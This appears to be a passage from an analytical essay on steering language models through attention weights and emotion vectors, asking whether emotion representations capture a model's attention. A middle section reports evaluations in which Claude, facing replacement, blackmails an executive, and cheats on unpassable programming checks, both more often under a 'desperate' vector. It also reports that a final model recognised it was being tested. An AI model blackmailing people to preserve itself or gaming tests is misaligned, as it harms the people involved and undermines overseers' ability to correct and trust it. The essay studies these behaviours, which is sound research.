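Cᵢ is the sum of the weights for the query at position i after the multiplication. In the earlier example with four tokens, "budget" had a weight of 0.61 and "fire" 0.22. If the user marks "fire", its weight rises to 0.97 and that of "budget" falls to 0.03. Adding about 4.6 to the "fire" score before the softmax would have the same effect, because e^4.6 is about 100.

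Steering a selected few heads worked better than steering all of them. To select them, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, steering 50 to 100 gave the best results.

In one task, the prompt contains an old fact and a new one, for example that Kevin Garnett was previously a professional basketball player but is currently a baseball player. Without steering, LLaMA-7B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 58.5% of cases. Steering attention toward the new fact raised this to 98.8%, even though the researchers had used other tasks to choose which heads to steer. Putting asterisks around the new fact in the prompt did not help (57.7%).

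Another task shows that the extra weight can also make answers less accurate. The model receives a short biography and has to state the person's occupation in JSON, a data format. When the researchers marked the instruction, again using heads chosen on other tasks, the share of answers in valid JSON rose from 60% to 88%, but the share with the right occupation fell from 55% to 49%, probably because the extra weight on the instruction left less for the biography, which contains the answer. When they also used this task to choose the heads, the share with the right occupation rose to 85%. In GPT-J, an older model, the same procedure still lowered that share, from 25% to 19%.

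Such a loss would satisfy condition 3, which requires harm to the task. But PASTA does not meet condition 2, because the user chose the marked text and the task called for it. If an experimenter marked the line about the fire instead and asked for the salaries, the summary might lose some figures. But the line would have gained its weight from the mark, as a line about stationery could. Similarly, if someone turned the writer's head towards the smoke, she would be looking at it, but it would not have captured her attention.

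Later methods differ mainly in how they apply the extra weight. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares PASTA with SpotLight and InstABoost, which both steer all the heads. SpotLight guarantees the instruction a minimum share of the attention weight, and InstABoost adds a fixed amount to the instruction's attention scores. Work on highlighting parts of a prompt continued in March 2026 with *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) and *PRISM-Δ* (2026). The results with PASTA are good evidence that changing attention weights can change which information a model acts on, but they don't establish whether anything in a text makes a model change its own attention weights in this way.

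### Adding an emotion to the residual stream

The other kind of steering adds a vector d to the residual stream:

x → x + αd

The number α sets the strength. To find a suitable d, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that appear in neutral dialogues, which left a direction typical of stories about that emotion, such as fear.

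Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied a much smaller model, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. They gave it 480 descriptions of everyday events, such as a successful brainstorming session, without using any emotion words, and told it to reply in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They calculated a direction for each emotion from these runs. They then removed the instruction and added the direction to the residual stream in layers 11 to 20. On a new set of events, 91.22% of the replies expressed the intended emotion.

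Next, to find the components responsible, they disabled attention heads one at a time to measure how much each contributed to an emotion's direction, and calculated the contribution of each neuron in the feed-forward networks. They combined the most important heads and neurons into what they call an emotion circuit. Adding emotion-specific activity to these components alone produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies, slightly more than the 98.96% achieved by telling the model which emotion to express.

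All these figures measure emotional expression. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched the target emotion, with instructions to focus on tone. A model could pass this test by imitating the tone of an emotion. The lay summary of *Do LLMs “Feel”?* for a 2026 conference also describes the result as control of the model's "emotional expression". The experiment did not test whether a model steered towards fear would overlook a salary figure or do worse at an unrelated task.

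Wang and colleagues suggest that the model generates the emotion internally instead of complying with a request, because its replies included spontaneous exclamations such as "Whoa?!" But they calculated each emotion's direction from runs in which the prompt told the model to reply in that emotion. Adding the direction may therefore restore the effect of the missing instruction.

Wang and colleagues steered the circuit by changing the outputs of its attention heads. These outputs are calculated after the softmax, so a steered head could keep exactly the same attention weights. Steering might change the weights in later layers, but the study reports no measurements of them.

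The method also worked less well on a second model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even at double strength, steering the circuit succeeded in only 66.18% of cases on average, and in 18% for anger. Disabling the top-ranked head in every layer lowered the emotion scores by 62 to 153 points, depending on the emotion, but disabling a random head in every layer lowered them by 129. It is therefore less clear that the selected heads have a special role in emotion in this model.

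### When emotion representations change what a model does

The study of Claude provides stronger evidence because it measured actions as well as tone. In one test, Claude plays an AI assistant at a company and learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The test used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a twentieth of the typical length of a residual stream vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to zero.

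In another test, Claude had to write programs to pass a set of checks, but no honest solution could pass them all. Across seven such tasks, it cheated about 5% of the time when Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they added it. In one example with the vector added, the text showed no clear sign of desperation. The vector can therefore affect Claude's choices without making it sound desperate, which the tests of emotional style could not have shown.

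An angry person can lose control and defeat her own purposes, and steering Claude with the "angry" vector had a similar effect. Moderate steering increased blackmail. With stronger steering, Claude told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over the executive.

The main experiments measured the residual stream and Claude's behaviour, but not whether softmax attention changed too. In an experiment on preferences, the researchers added the "blissful" vector to the words describing one of two activities, and Claude became more likely to choose that activity. The activity's rating rose by 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to turn an even choice into one it would win about 77% of the time. The effect was strong only in the middle layers. In the appendix, the researchers suggest that attention heads there may attend to the option with the more pleasant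 associations, which they could test by recording the attention weights.

Softmax attention is also part of their account of how Claude keeps track of emotions. The vectors represent the emotion relevant to the current words, whoever it belongs to, so the same "afraid" vector can be active for a frightened user, a character in a story or Claude itself. In one experiment, a user said that her marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the later layers, the "happy" vector remained more active in the "good" version, even during the identical description, and the difference grew again just before Claude's reply.

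The researchers also looked for a representation of a speaker's emotion that stays active throughout a conversation. They trained a classifier to detect emotions that speakers felt but did not always express. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, however, its responses were weak, and the strongest were to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that any lasting state is either encoded in a more complex way or stored implicitly in the keys and values of earlier tokens, from which softmax attention can retrieve it when needed.

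Softmax attention may retrieve an emotion representation when it is needed to predict the next words. Emotional capture would also require that representation to change what softmax attention retrieves next.

### How an added vector changes the attention weights

Suppose that an experimenter adds d to the vector xᵢ at position i. A head's query at that position then becomes:

(xᵢ + d) W_Q = xᵢ W_Q + d W_Q

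The head compares this query with the key xⱼ W_K of each earlier token j, so the token's score becomes:

new sᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + (d W_Q · xⱼ W_K) / √dₖ

The last term is the change in the score. Its first part, d W_Q, comes from the added vector and is the same for every token, but the keys differ. A fear vector could therefore raise the score of "fire" without changing the score of "budget". If it raised every score by the same amount, the weights would not change.

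If the dot product of d W_Q and the key of "fire" is 16 and the divisor is 8, as before, then the score of "fire" rises by 2. The table shows the result if the scores of the other three tokens stay the same.

| Token | Old score | New score | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| budget | 2 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| fire | 1 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| comma | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

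"Budget" loses more than half its weight although its own score is the same as before. The head's matrices have not changed either.

Experimenters often add the vector at many positions, which changes the keys as well as the queries. If they add it at every position, each score gains two more terms:

(xᵢ W_Q · d W_K) / √dₖ + (d W_Q · d W_K) / √dₖ

Neither of the two extra terms depends on j, so they raise or lower all the scores equally and don't affect the weights. If the experimenter adds the vector only to certain words, as in the preference experiment, only the keys of those words change, so those words can gain or lose weight even if the query is unchanged. In models that adjust queries and keys for position, the two terms do not cancel exactly.

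The derivation leaves out layer normalization, which most models use to rescale each residual stream vector before computing queries and keys. If adding d makes the vector longer, the rescaling shrinks the rest of its content. When d is at right angles to the original vector and a twentieth as long, it increases the length by about 0.1%, so the correction is tiny. When d is half as long as the original, the strength used in the preference experiment, the increase is about 12%.

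The derivation also does not establish how large the effect is in a trained model. In many heads, W_Q may map a fear vector to nearly zero, and the figure of 2 is invented. The same algebra applies to a vector for French cooking, which might raise the score of "butter". A shift in attention weights after adding an emotion representation would therefore not be specific to emotion.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) examined attention weights in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B people's accounts of emotional experiences and asked it to name the emotion. For every layer, they recorded the three tokens that received the most weight from the last position. The early layers mainly attended to syntactic tokens, and layer 9 was the first to favour emotionally important words. When they copied the attention output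 around layers 9 to 11 from one account to another, the model often named the first account's emotion for the second.

This was not capture, because the model's task was to identify an emotion. Researchers could make the same measurement while a model summarises salaries, with and without an added fear vector, to see whether words about danger receive more attention weight when they are irrelevant to the task.

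### The argument from a fixed structure

Goldenberg and Gross responded to the study of Claude in June 2026. Their argument against emotional reorganisation in a language model has three steps:

1. Emotions reorganise processing, including attention, the speed of decisions and motivation.
2. Each forward pass through a language model is fixed in its structure.
3. So the model's emotion representations do not reorganise its processing and only modulate its output, as any other feature of the context does.

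They treat the changes in step 1 as parts of an emotion, not just its results. This fits fear and anger but may be too strong for quiet contentment. Step 2 is correct if it means that the parameters and the order of operations stay the same.

Step 3 does not follow from these premises. Goldenberg and Gross say that the model undergoes "no sustained shift in how incoming information is weighted". But in the example above, the weight of "budget" fell from 0.61 to 0.25 while the matrices and the order of operations stayed the same. Fixed operations can weight information differently when their input changes. Similarly, when a person is suddenly frightened, much of what changes is the activity in their brain, while its wiring stays largely the same.

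Goldenberg and Gross could reply that the brain also has chemical signals, such as norepinephrine, that change the responses of many regions at once. The closest equivalent in a transformer may be a vector that remains in the residual stream, since every later layer at that position can read it. But each head reads it through its own matrices, and other positions receive it only if softmax attention carries it there. Whether the vector's effect amounts to broad reorganisation depends on how many heads respond and whether their responses have anything in common.

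The comparison with other contextual features is a better objection. A fear vector and a cooking vector change scores in the same way mathematically, and the steering studies described here do not show that emotion representations have a special effect on attention. An experimenter could add each vector, scaled to the same length, while the model summarises the memo. If the fear vector shifted weight towards signs of danger across many heads, and the model handled the salary figures worse than it did with the cooking vector, the effect would resemble fear much more closely. Goldenberg and Gross say that lasting changes of this kind across several systems would persuade them.

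They also object that Claude's emotion vectors are too consistent. Brain imaging has not found a distinct and reliable pattern of activity for each human emotion, so they think a stable fear vector resembles the learned meaning of a word more than an emotion. But Sofroniew and colleagues obtained each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, which would produce a single direction even if the stories differed considerably. A fixed vector can also have different effects in different texts, because the change in each attention score depends on the keys in the text.

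Claude's representations also respond to context. In one prompt, a user writes that she feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even though the user still said she felt great. This counts as an interpretation of the situation, but it does not show whose fear the vector represents. The same vectors apply to Claude, its users and fictional characters, so they may be better understood as concepts of emotions than as Claude's own emotions.

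### Persistence, speed and motivation

The strongest remaining objection is that Claude's emotion vectors don't persist as human emotions do. Someone who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors mostly change to match the sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that persistence may be the wrong thing to expect from a transformer, because it can look up earlier tokens, while a brain needs continuing activity to maintain a state.

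This is a good reason not to require a vector that stays active at every position, but not to drop condition 5, which requires the emotion's priority to last and to resist other goals. A woman can look up in her diary that she was furious in March without still being furious. If she were still furious, she would keep returning to the subject while trying to do something else. Likewise, to meet condition 5, a model would have to keep retrieving the mention of the fire, or information derived from it, while working on the salaries. The anniversary experiment does not test this, because a couple's difficulties are relevant to advice about their party.

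Steering often obscures whether an emotion representation amounts to capture, because the experimenter can keep adding the vector for as long as the model runs. A better test would add it for a few tokens, stop, and measure how long the effect lasts. Wang and colleagues describe their simpler method as adding the emotion at the last token of the user's message. If the software added it only there, the emotion affected the rest of the reply through stored keys and values or through the words already written. But the replies were limited to two sentences, and no other goal competed with the emotion.

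Goldenberg and Gross are right that fear cannot speed up a standard transformer by making a forward pass skip a layer. But a model that reasons in writing can still decide sooner by writing fewer tokens before it acts. An experimenter could count how many options it considers before sending the blackmail email, with and without the "desperate" vector. If the vector made it choose after two options instead of six, that would resemble a frightened person's haste. Fewer tokens alone would not show haste, because a calm model may also be brief when a question is easy.

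There is already some evidence that steering can change motivation. The same "desperate" vector made Claude more willing both to blackmail someone and to cheat at programming, which are quite different actions. In both cases, the immediate goal seems to have gained priority over acting honestly or ethically. Goldenberg and Gross say that a change in the probability of the next token is not enough, but any change in a language model's motivation has to affect its output through those probabilities, much as a person's motivation has to affect her behaviour through her muscles. The important question is whether the same change in priorities explains the different actions.

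Another explanation is that the vector specifies what kind of character the model is writing. It would then change the character's choices without necessarily disturbing the processing that produces them. This is hard to rule out, because Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and Claude to a character. Even if this comparison is right, the character's motives can have real effects when the model sends emails or writes software.

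A test could give Claude a strict goal that a desperate character would have no reason to abandon, such as copying a list of salaries accurately. If the vector made Claude return to its own predicament and miscopy the list, that interference with a competing goal would be closer to Frijda's control precedence than a higher rate of blackmail is, because the threatened replacement was already the model's main problem in the blackmail test.

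### Does an outside cause disqualify steering?

Research on animals suggests that steering can tell us something about capture, even though the experimenter causes the change. Lindsay describes experiments on the frontal eye field, a brain area that helps to control eye movements. Stimulating its neurons too weakly to move the eyes produces effects similar to those of covert attention, which is attention to one place while the eyes point at another. The stimulation comes from outside, but it can still show what these neurons do.

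That conclusion depends on other evidence that the frontal eye field helps to direct attention when nobody is stimulating it. There is some evidence of this kind for Claude's emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each without steering, and the "desperate" vector tended to be more active in the versions that led to more blackmail. So when the experimenters steered with this vector, they were adding to a representation that the text already activates and that is plausibly connected to the behaviour.

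The case for PASTA is weaker because, although the heads it steers are part of the normal model, it may impose weights that those heads would never produce by themselves. Emotion vectors can also exceed their normal range. Scaled to half the typical length of the residual stream, the "blissful" vector made Claude respond to a question about defrauding elderly people with cheerful remarks about brightening someone's day. A failure at that strength could mean that the model no longer understood the question, rather than that bliss had distracted it.

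Steering could therefore produce a state with the same function as attention or emotion, even though its cause is external. But steering alone cannot demonstrate emotional capture, because conditions 2 and 4 concern how and why an item is selected. An experimenter who adds fear directly bypasses the item and whatever would have made it matter. The result can show how fear would affect the salary figures, but not that the line about the fire produces fear.

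The experimenter could test that missing link by subtraction. She would first give the model a memo that reports deaths in the storeroom. If this made the salary figures less accurate, she would remove the "afraid" component from the residual stream as the model writes its summary and, as a control, separately remove an unrelated component of the same size. If only removing the "afraid" component restored the figures, the line about the deaths would have caused the errors partly through the model's representation of fear, without the experimenter adding any.
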